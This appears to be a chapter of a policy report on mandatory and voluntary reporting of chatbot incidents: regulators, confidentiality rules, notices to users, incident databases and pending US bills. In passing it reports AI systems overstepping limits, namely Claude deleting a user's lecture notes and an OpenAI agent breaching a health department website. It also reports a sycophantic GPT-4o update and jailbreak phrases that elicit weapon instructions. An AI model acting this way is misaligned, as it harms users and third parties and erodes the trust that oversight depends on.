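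### One office or several

From January 2027, a developer that loses control of a model could have to report this to two agencies in Illinois, one each in California and New York, and the EU's AI Office. The White House is adding another reporting channel. According to Hoefer, its new AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

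Cybersecurity shows the risk of dividing incident reports among agencies. Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements for cyber incidents, some of which duplicate one another, making the data hard to combine. A single office would see patterns that separate agencies miss. For example, if a model gave bad advice about drugs, loans and tenancy law after an update, three regulators might each see only a small problem in their own field.

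Sector regulators also leave gaps. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that reports to existing regulators probably wouldn't capture the new kinds of harm from frontier AI, and gave AI companions as one example. The United States has the same problem, since most general chatbots fall outside the FDA's rules and probably the CPSC's too.

However, the Commerce Department has no particular expertise in drug interactions or suicide, whereas the FDA does and can also order companies to act. A regulator's powers seem to matter. Wei and Heim cite a study that found consumers made 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints, on average, where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices.

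It can also help to keep some reports away from the regulator. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million voluntary safety reports since 1975 to NASA, which has no power to punish them. When American railways copied the system, also with NASA's help, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they may well behave more like the railways. A neutral office is therefore worth having to collect near misses and lessons, but a rule shouldn't rely on it for deaths and injuries. In the Bloomberg Government article, The Future Society, a non-profit group, suggests a similar split for a national database, with compulsory reports of deaths and other grave events and voluntary reports of near misses.

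For compulsory reports, the most practical model is probably the US Coast Guard's National Response Center. A company that spills oil or has a railway accident contacts this one office, which passes the report to the responsible agency. A chatbot version could send reports of dangerous drug advice to the FDA, misleading safety claims to the FTC, and reports about children to state attorneys general, and keep a copy of each to look for patterns. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a looser arrangement, which Wei and Heim describe as a single reporting standard for government, industry and non-profit groups. That would make the records comparable, but a company or user would still have to work out where to send a report.

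Since the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, a defined group of providers have reported serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, with the same deadlines as before, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The study also argues that a reporting duty can't be enforced in practice if it is missing even one essential element, such as a deadline, a named authority or fines.

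Many reports about companion and general chatbots will fall under no existing regulator, so a central office that can only forward reports would have nowhere to send them. The law would also have to let the office investigate those cases itself, including by asking the company for its logs.

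## Deciding what the public and users are told

American AI reporting laws mostly allow a central office to receive prompt, honest reports about a chatbot and pass nothing on to the people who use it. The usual justification is that companies write more openly in private. That supports keeping some parts of a report confidential, but it is a poor reason to hide the whole incident, especially from a user who may be about to act on a dangerous answer.

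### The argument for confidential reports

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The company knows things about a failure that nobody else can find out.
2. It will leave some of them out if anyone can read the report or use it in court.
3. The regulator will act on what it reads, so the public benefits without seeing the report.
4. The public loses less from secrecy than it gains from candour.

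Few people dispute that the company knows more, since it holds the logs. People disagree more about whether exposure makes reports less candid. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would also interest a plaintiff or prosecutor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute likewise told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to litigation. In the same article, Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society argued that a well-designed system reduces that risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and improved can show that it acted reasonably.

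They could both be right about different companies, because a report helps a company that fixed a fault in two days and hurts one that knew about it for six months. Unfortunately, a regulator most needs the report from the slow company.

Fear of exposure also discourages companies from reporting some things more than others. Carmakers give dates and vehicle counts in defect reports that they know NHTSA will publish, because the law requires it and a regulator can check both against records. Making a company disclose that its expert testers had doubts is much harder. Confidentiality is therefore more useful for explanations and judgements than for basic facts.

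The weakest premise is that the regulator will act. NHTSA had early-warning data about the Chevrolet Cobalt's airbags and did not open an investigation. If only the regulator has the report, nobody else can tell when it has missed something.

What the public loses when companies keep incidents secret depends on whether anyone is still in danger. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when companies don't have to announce a data breach, customers may learn of it only from an alert that their information is on the dark web. Secrecy can also hurt careful companies. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argued in the same article that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

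### How aviation protects people who report

The best-known confidential system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can use it to report a hazard or their own mistake. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and returns it as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It alerts the FAA to urgent hazards without naming anyone, and publishes its findings periodically. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let the system's analysts and managers also work for the FAA or an airline.

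The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them for enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a finding against the reporter, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a certificate if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
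- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. A report to NASA also does not replace any report that other rules require.

### Why the analogy is weak for chatbot companies

Aviation's confidential reporting system protects individuals. A pilot who drifts off course may be the only person who knows why, and could lose their career by admitting it. Keeping chatbot incident reports confidential would mostly protect the company, which decides how much testing to do, earns money from the product and holds the evidence.

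The closest equivalent to the pilot is an employee, such as a tester, who thinks a new model is behaving strangely, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the flattering GPT-4o update. An aviation-style channel would hide the tester's name from both the employer and the government. It would be a useful addition to a disclosure rule, but protecting the tester is no reason to shield the employer.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a report about a chatbot with several hundred million users could come from only a few companies.

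The accident exclusion also matters because a death that a chatbot may have contributed to is equivalent to an aviation accident, so whoever reported it would get no protection.

Aviation has a separate disclosure programme for companies, with a less encouraging record. Under the FAA's *AC 00-58A*, an earlier version of its rules, a company that disclosed its own violation immediately and met four other conditions received a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty. The FAA then treated the case as closed unless the company failed to complete an agreed fix. According to Shackelford's *FAA will not disclose information from the voluntary disclosure reporting program*, the agency keeps these disclosures secret because it believes publishing them would discourage companies from making them.

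The Department of Transportation inspector general's *OIG Statement on SWA* describes how Southwest Airlines used the programme in 2007. On 14 March, Southwest discovered that it had violated an order to inspect some of its Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks, and it told an FAA inspector the next day. The inspector did not make the airline ground the planes, and Southwest flew them for nine more days, on 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Meanwhile, the inspector encouraged the airline to make a formal disclosure, which would let it avoid any penalty.

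Southwest told the FAA quickly, but that did not help the people who boarded those flights. Seven years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general was still asking for better supervision of the programme in *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014).

The FAA says the current programme excludes anyone whom regulations already require to report failures, malfunctions and defects, although aircraft makers have had their own voluntary route since the FAA's *AC 00-68* (2016). Aviation therefore offers leniency mainly for information that companies could otherwise have withheld. A chatbot rule that required reports and also barred their use against the company would be more lenient than aviation's.

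### The confidentiality terms of three AI reporting rules

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal bill H.R. 9477 all keep individual reports from the public, but they differ in what the government and the courts can do with those reports. The terms below come from the text of H.R. 9477, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

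| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws |
| Sharing within government | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies; the office must consider telling the attorney general | Other agencies, including police and intelligence, under the same limits on use |
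| Regular summary | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2028 | None |
| Use as evidence against the developer | No specific bar | No specific bar | Barred in civil, criminal and administrative cases |
| Use to regulate or penalise the developer | No specific bar | No specific bar | Barred, except to enforce the reporting duty; agencies may still respond to a danger |
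| Liability for the incident itself | No special protection | Existing rights and remedies continue | Continues if others can prove it with independent information |

California and New York exempt the reports from public records requests, but that alone doesn't stop an injured person from asking the company for its copy during a lawsuit. H.R. 9477 would stop this, and would also protect any communication or material the company created only to prepare the report. Chat logs would usually remain available because they already existed, but a company could conduct its whole investigation as preparation for the report and so keep its best account of the failure out of court.

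Under H.R. 9477's exception for independent information, the company can be candid and the victim can still sue, but victims can look for independent evidence only if they suspect that something went wrong. The bill requires neither a public summary nor a notice to users. A woman who had a serious bleed after taking a chatbot's advice wouldn't know that thousands of others had received the same answer, so she might never consider suing.

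The limit on government use is also unclear. The Commerce Department could use a report to prevent a risk to public safety but not to "regulate" the developer that sent it. If the department used a report to order that developer to change its model, lawyers could argue about whether it was preventing a risk or regulating the developer.

The yearly state summaries will probably tell the public little. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may cover few incidents because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If there is only one, officials will have to describe it vaguely or let readers guess which company was involved. New York's office has more freedom because it can add anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as this doesn't compromise trade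 secrets or security.

In *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), an Indian government committee recommended a national incident database that would protect confidentiality and encourage organisations to report "without the threat of penalties". Individuals could report too. The committee also wanted regulators to keep enforcing existing laws when an AI system breaks them, so a company wouldn't escape punishment merely by filing a report. It did not specify whether a regulator could use that report as evidence.

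The guidelines are recommendations, which is common outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22% of the relevant provisions it examined were in binding law. Separating reports from penalties makes good sense for a voluntary database, which may otherwise be empty. Where reports are compulsory, a narrower protection would be enough. A rule could keep a company's explanation of the cause out of court if the report was prompt and honest, but let anyone use the dates, counts and logs. It could be combined with a clause like the FDA's, under which a report isn't necessarily an admission. The two together would protect the most sensitive passages without hiding the event.

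### When to notify affected users

A company can warn its users and still keep its engineering report confidential. A warning is most useful when the user can still do something about the failure. Someone who received dangerous drug advice last week may not have taken the pills yet, and a man whose conversation about his drinking appeared in a stranger's account can at least prepare for the consequences. The company should message both of them individually.

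The flattering GPT-4o update is a harder case because nobody could tell which users it had led to bad decisions, so individual warnings would have been guesswork. OpenAI could instead have shown a notice in ChatGPT to everyone who had used the faulty version, with the dates, so that they could reread any advice they had relied on. A minor error, such as a wrong release date for a film, needs no notice.

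Suppose a company called Larch trains and runs its own chatbot. On 3 March it releases an update that makes answers shorter, and the chatbot begins telling some people on blood thinners that they can safely take ibuprofen. Larch restores the old version on 18 March. Its logs from this period contain 60,000 conversations about blood thinners and painkillers. Staff grade a random sample of 2,000 and find 160 dangerous answers, or 8%, which suggests about 4,800 in all.

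Larch still has to work out which 4,800 conversations were dangerous. Its software flags 9,000 conversations, including 4,560 (95%) of the dangerous ones. If each conversation belongs to a different user, Larch will warn 4,440 people who received a safe answer and miss 240 who didn't. Writing to all 60,000 users would miss nobody but would send 55,200 unnecessary warnings. For drug advice, messaging the 9,000 flagged users and giving everyone else a general notice is probably a reasonable compromise.

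Larch won't be able to contact some users directly, including those who didn't sign in and those whose conversations it has deleted. A notice on the chatbot's opening page and an announcement through pharmacists would reach some of them.

### What a notice should say

Data breach notices and car recall letters are the obvious precedents for telling users about a chatbot incident. California requires a breach notice to explain what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the customer can do. If more than 500,000 people are affected, the company can use email, its website and the news media instead of individual letters.

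Federal rules for car recall letters are stricter about the danger. The carmaker must describe the defect, the risk, any precautions and the free remedy, and mark the envelope as a safety recall. It can't state or imply that there is no defect.

A chatbot incident notice should be as blunt as a car recall letter but more discreet. A recall letter reveals only what car somebody drives, while a message headed "Your conversations about suicide" could reveal far more to a parent, an employer or a violent partner who sees it. The company should send a neutral alert and put the details behind the user's login, although fewer people will open it.

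Larch's notice could read:

> Between 3 and 18 March, our chatbot may have told you that ibuprofen is safe with your blood thinner. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor has approved it. Do not stop your blood thinner. If you have already taken both, call a pharmacist or doctor today. If you are bleeding heavily, call an ambulance.

The sentence about not stopping the blood thinner is essential. Some readers will remember only that their medicine is dangerous, and a person who stops a blood thinner suddenly could have a stroke. If just one in 1,000 of the 9,000 recipients made that mistake, the notice would put nine people at risk. Larch should have a doctor or pharmacist check the wording and test it on a few patients before sending the notice.

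Notices about suicide need even more care. A message that quotes an unsafe reply could repeat the harm, and an apology sent months later could bring back a crisis that has passed. Offering these users help from a trained person is probably better than sending them an account of the failure, though the company should give the details to any of them who ask. If an adult user has died, the company shouldn't automatically send the conversations to relatives, because the conversations may contain things the user never wanted them to know.

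A notice also reveals that the company has searched private conversations. Larch should tell users that software selected them and whether an employee read any of their conversations. People who get too many warnings will start ignoring them, which is another reason to reserve individual notices for serious harm.

Larch can also use the notice to ask whether the person took ibuprofen and what happened. This may be its only way to learn how many people the answer injured.

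### What to leave out of a public account

A company should not publish a user's private conversation unless the user, or someone entitled to decide for them, agrees. Removing the name may not be enough to protect the user's identity, since a description like "a retired bus driver in a small town who takes warfarin" could identify a man to his neighbours. The company can usually describe the typical wrong answer in its own words instead, which gives other developers enough information to test their models.

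Some technical details would help attackers. If a particular phrase gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, publishing that phrase before the fix would be reckless. It may still work on other companies' models afterwards, so the regulator should warn those companies privately before the phrase is published. Companies should be allowed to delay only the detail that would help attackers, and should still disclose the rest of the incident. Disclosing that a chatbot gave bad advice about ibuprofen, for example, wouldn't help attackers.

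SB 53 has a sensible rule for published safety documents that could also apply to incident disclosures. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can (text in AGORA). They must also keep the full version for five years.

### Limits on compelled speech

In the United States, a company could argue that a rule requiring it to publish an account of its failures violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The most useful precedent for a regulator is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose in advertisements that clients might have to pay costs. Under that ruling, governments have more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's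 own services, as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court ruled against notices that California required in pregnancy centres, but said it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

Other rulings show how a chatbot disclosure rule could fail in court. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a requirement that companies say which of their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The judges objected to making companies pass moral judgement on their own goods. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court considered these reports opinions on controversial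 subjects, so the state needed a much stronger justification.

Keeping disclosures confidential may not avoid the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though California would have kept those assessments from the public.

A chatbot rule has some advantages over the laws in these cases. It concerns what a company's own product told its customers, whereas social media rules concern posts by other people. A warning about ibuprofen also looks much like an ordinary safety warning. Dates, model versions and numbers of users should be fairly safe to require. Requiring a company to say that it "endangered vulnerable people" would invite a legal challenge, and requiring it to count "harmful" political answers might too.

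Unsafe replies about suicide fall between these examples, since graders have to judge whether a reply is unsafe. The rule would be easier to defend if it defined unsafe replies narrowly in clinical terms, such as replies that give instructions for self-harm, or counted failures against the company's own published standard. No wording can rule out a lawsuit, so the legislature should put the public summary requirement in a separate provision. If a court struck down that provision, the requirements for confidential reports and notices to users could stay in force.

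### One incident at two levels

H.R. 9477, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require a description of the event, the date of discovery, the likely cause and the implications for public safety. A useful chatbot report needs many more fields. The table shows Larch's final report to the regulator next to the summary it would publish. All details are invented.

| Field | Confidential report | Public summary |
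|---|---|---|
| Product | Exact model version and system prompt | Larch chatbot, version released on 3 March |
| What it did | 50 randomly chosen dangerous conversations, without names | It told some people on blood thinners that ibuprofen was safe |
| Start and end | 3 March, 09:10, to 18 March, 16:40 | 3 to 18 March |
| First warning | Pharmacist's complaint of 9 March, with the names of staff who handled it | A pharmacist complained on 9 March; Larch read the complaint on 17 March |
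| First report to the regulator | 19 March | 19 March |
| Dangerous conversations | About 4,800, with the sample, grading instructions and calculation | About 4,800; probably between 4,100 and 5,500 |
| Failure rate | 0.5% before, 8% during and 0.6% after, with the graders' results | The same three rates |
| Known harm | One hospital stay for bleeding, with dates and medical details the patient agreed to share | One report of serious bleeding; link not confirmed |
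| Cause | Training changes, internal messages and a tester's objection | Training for shorter answers removed some safety warnings |
| Why tests missed it | Full list of test questions and results | Tests before release did not cover this drug combination |
| Fix | Code changes, new tests and the settings of the safety filter | Old version restored; new drug tests added; filter settings withheld because they could help people bypass it |
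| Notice to users | Search method, error rates and number of failed deliveries | 9,000 users contacted; advice for everyone else |

The range for dangerous conversations accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the graders. The standard error of the 8% rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. Adding and subtracting about twice that gives 6.8% to 9.2%, or roughly 4,100 to 5,500 of the 60,000 conversations.

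Larch should warn users as soon as it knows that the advice is dangerous, even if it has to tell them that the cause is still unknown. It can publish the summary before the final report, once the regulator has the main facts, and correct it as the investigation continues.

Larch's lawyers would probably object most to publishing the dates when the pharmacist complained and when somebody read the complaint, eight days later. Those dates would help anyone suing the company, but they would also show other chatbot companies that reading pharmacists' complaints was the faster remedy here. The regulator could confirm both dates from Larch's records. The names of the staff and the tester's objection can stay in the confidential report.

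## What incident databases can and cannot do

Until regulators publish summaries like Larch's, anyone studying chatbot failures has to rely largely on public incident databases, which outsiders compile mainly from the news. These databases preserve individual cases well, but they are a poor guide to how often chatbots fail. A regulator could still use them to identify incidents that a company should have reported but didn't.

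### Where the cases come from

| Database | Source of cases | Who classifies them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | Numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | News reports and public submissions | Human editors | 1,060 cases in a 2025 analysis by Xiao and colleagues |
| OECD monitor | A service that tracks world news | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
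| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | Language models | 1,600 incidents |

A small group of volunteers finds most of the AI Incident Database's cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident or one already in the database. They record allegations and, as Atherton and McGregor explain, don't rule on whether every claim is true. The AIAAIC repository works in much the same way. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires that the event "becomes public", and in practice this limit applies to all four.

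The OECD uses language models at nearly every step of its AI incident monitoring. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model discards irrelevant events and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The larger model then classifies each article separately, and the majority decides. Another model writes the summary and labels from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the articles, and the models also make mistakes. One November 2026 summary in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes AI-assisted cyberattacks in Hyderabad "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the event is classified as a hazard, with the explanation that nobody had reported any harm.

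The MIT tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them by cause, type of risk and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns in *How is AI harming us?* that nobody has yet completed a systematic check of the labels. In a pilot check reported in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified 10 incidents. Their agreement score on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After the researchers revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers had revised the instructions using the same 10 incidents, so the result may not hold for others.

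The share of these cases that involves chatbots is uncertain. Editors added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, put 11 of them (7%) in a group for chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. One of the 11 concerned an AI-generated video. Other groups also included chatbot failures, such as false legal quotations from Claude and a Meta support bot that reportedly let people take over Instagram accounts. The share is therefore probably above 7%, but it is unlikely to be much more than half, because systems that generate video, voices or images account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

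The OECD's chatbot label is also an unreliable measure of chatbot failures. It appears on three of 16 entries from 9 and 10 November 2026, but only one of the three concerned something a chatbot did wrong. In another, an employee had uploaded photographs to ChatGPT, and in the third, a security firm had exploited a flaw in other software to reach Claude customers' account data.

### One case in two databases

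The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI's failure to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting as Incident 1375. The record has a short summary and 45 linked reports, which makes it a good starting point for a journalist or lawyer. It is dated 10 February 2026, the day of the shooting, although OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025. Anyone using that date to measure how quickly OpenAI responded would miss those eight months. According to *Why We Need to Know More*, the AIAAIC repository's dates were even vaguer in 2022, giving only the year of an incident.

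The MIT tracker adds labels to the same case, such as the type of risk, whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional and how severe it was. These make similar cases easier to find, but they add no facts. They also require difficult judgements here, since the model's severity rating could cover the shooting or only OpenAI's part in it.

Both databases depend on what others have published. They can't show the shooter's full conversations unless OpenAI or a court releases them. They also can't show how many other accounts OpenAI had banned for similar reasons without telling the police, which a regulator would probably want to know first.

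The OECD's entries have the same limits. One describes how Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. The entry labels the harm as economic and the people affected as consumers, but it leaves out which version of Claude he used, exactly what he told it to do, and whether other users had lost files.

### What never reaches a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters between an incident and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would pass all six.

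Some incidents are also more likely than others to pass the filters. A shocking reply to an American user has a good chance of getting through if it spreads on social media. If the woman in the earlier example had taken the ibuprofen and had a bleed, her case would probably have failed at the second filter, because her doctors might never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

Even the incidents that editors accept can take a long time to appear in a database. At least eight of the 11 incidents in Atherton's chatbot group were ten months old or more when editors added them. Editors' interests also affect which incidents they add. The same batch included at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, partly because Atherton had searched the local press there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

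News stories seldom explain why a system failed. Richards and colleagues describe a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. But that study could draw on detailed reports from official investigators, which most incidents in the database lack.

Duplicates inflate the totals. The OECD gathers articles about an event for only four days, so a later lawsuit can appear as a new incident. When the framework's researchers searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained.

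One entry can also cover thousands of people. The same search found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and a language model estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That estimate doesn't count bad answers from the chatbot.

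### When incidents double and use triples

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME. But ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled during 2024 alone, so the rise doesn't show that chatbots became more dangerous. An invented example shows why:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | Doubled |
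| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million | Tripled |
| Incidents per million conversations | 10 | 6.7 | Fell by a third |

If incidents doubled while use of a chatbot more than doubled, a newspaper could accurately report the increase and the company could still be right that its chatbot had become safer to use, even though twice as many people had been harmed.

The company's reply also depends on the database catching the same share of incidents every year. Suppose it caught 10% in the first year and 5% in the second, because journalists had lost interest. The true totals would then be 1,000 and 4,000, and the rate would have risen by a third, from 100 to 133 per million conversations.

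The framework deals with this by estimating harm and exposure (the opportunities for harm to occur) separately. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts and over what period. The two trends then determine the category:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

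If the evidence is too weak, the analyst leaves the case unclassified. The invented example would count as mitigating if the share of incidents recorded had stayed the same.

The researchers tried this on American chatbot conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave the mitigating category a probability of 58.6%, the unclassifiable category 31.6% and the escalating category 9.8%.

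These estimates are shaky. No public source counts such conversations, so the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. They also took their failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, so the estimate of 4 million is probably much too high. The fall in the rate isn't independent evidence, because the researchers calculated the failures by multiplying conversations by OpenAI's test results. Dividing by conversations again just gives an average of those results. The method is sound, but it needs real counts of conversations and failures from the companies.

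The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing each theme's share of news coverage. But a theme's share can fall while the harm grows if reporters become more interested in something else.

### Linking new reports to known incidents

Software can help editors recognize when a new report describes an incident already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its program converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by similarity to a new report. The right incident was among the top three for 98.2% of 475 test reports, compared with 77.2% when the program used only titles and 58.4% for a standard keyword search.

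With this program, an editor could usually choose among three incidents instead of searching through 815. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment doesn't show whether the program can recognise a new one. In a second experiment, which added the training reports in date order, accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 95.3%. Chatbot cases may also be harder than average, because lawsuits over two different suicides can read very similarly. The OECD already uses a similar method to group events, but its monitor had 77 entries for those three cases.

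### What databases add to a compulsory scheme

A compulsory reporting scheme can obtain dates, counts and logs that journalists can't, but it depends on companies noticing failures and reporting them. Public databases can include cases that the company missed or did not disclose. They are open to everyone, whereas the American state laws on frontier AI keep individual reports confidential. Researchers can use public databases to see which companies stay silent after a failure, although the measured response rate depends heavily on what counts as a response.

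Public records also show patterns across companies and countries. The incidents added from May to July 2026 include false citations or quotations in legal work involving Claude, ChatGPT and Westlaw's CoCounsel. A developer that saw only its own case might blame a careless lawyer. The same batch includes allegations that people consulted ChatGPT before attacks in the United States, Finland and Israel, and a national regulator might have heard only about the one in its own country.

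Dixon and Frase favour combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. For chatbots, the main benefit would be that each source can expose gaps in the others.

### Finding the reports a company didn't send

A regulator could look for missing reports like this:

1. Every month, collect accounts of chatbot failures from complaints, lawsuits, news stories, whistleblowers and the public databases.
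2. Record the same details for each, including the company, the product, the dates, what the chatbot did and who was harmed.
3. Use software to find the most similar reports from that company, and have a person compare them.
4. If none matches, ask the company to search its logs and reply by a set date.
5. Record whether the failure fell outside the rule, the company didn't know about it, or the company knew and failed to report it.

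Lawsuits often quote the conversation but may arrive years later. Complaints come sooner, though many will be vague. California's attorney general will receive a steady supply of complaints about companion chatbots once the channel required by SB 1119 opens. Apart from the company itself, a whistleblower may be the only source who can show when the company first knew of a problem. An unmatched account is still only an allegation, so the regulator should treat it as a reason to ask questions.

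Matching can also give a rough estimate of how many cases everyone has missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a company files 40 reports in a year, and outside sources contain 30 cases that it should have reported, of which 12 are among the 40. The company reported 12/30, or 40%, of the cases that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all cases, the total would be 40/0.4 = 100. The regulator knows of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so an estimated 42 are missing from both the company's reports and the outside sources.

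The real number is probably higher. A company is more likely to report a failure that is already in the news, so it usually reports a smaller share of the cases that outsiders never found. Matching can't identify those cases, so the regulator would need to audit the company's logs.

### H.R. 9333 and a voluntary national database

Congress is considering a national database, but companies would not have to report to it. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on 18 June 2026. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a programme for the voluntary reporting of AI "flaws". Ross's office compares this to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which organisations use to find and fix known security holes in software.

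The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw broadly, covering conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit safety or security policy, whether or not anyone is harmed. The chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen would probably qualify even if the woman ignored it.

The bill would require a national database for flaws but would do much less about incidents. NIST would bring experts together to agree on definitions for incidents, draw up guidelines and support standard ways of reporting, and assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. It would have three years from the bill's passage to report to Congress. According to CyberScoop (2024), an earlier version by Ross and others cleared the same committee in 2024 as the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act; the new title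 replaces "Incident" with "Flaw".

A voluntary database is cheaper to run than a mandatory one, researchers can contribute to it, and companies may describe a near miss more openly when they face no penalty. Common definitions would also make every later scheme easier to run. But the comparison with software security is limited, because a researcher can often demonstrate a security hole on her own copy of a program, whereas a chatbot may answer differently the next time, and its developer may have replaced the model by then.

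Totals from voluntary reports are also hard to interpret, because a company that reports more flaws than its rival may just be more honest. A regulator could check the reports against outside sources to find what the rival left out, but could do little about it, because the rival had no duty to report.

Compulsory reporting costs more and will produce some guarded reports written by lawyers, but it lets a regulator demand missing reports. Australia has chosen this approach. According to the OECD, its prime minister announced in November 2026 an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

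The database proposed in H.R. 9333 would be useful for collecting researchers' findings and reports of near misses, but it would be a poor substitute for compulsory reports of deaths, injuries and known faults. Even if Congress passed the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, NIST's findings on incidents might not arrive until around the end of 2029.
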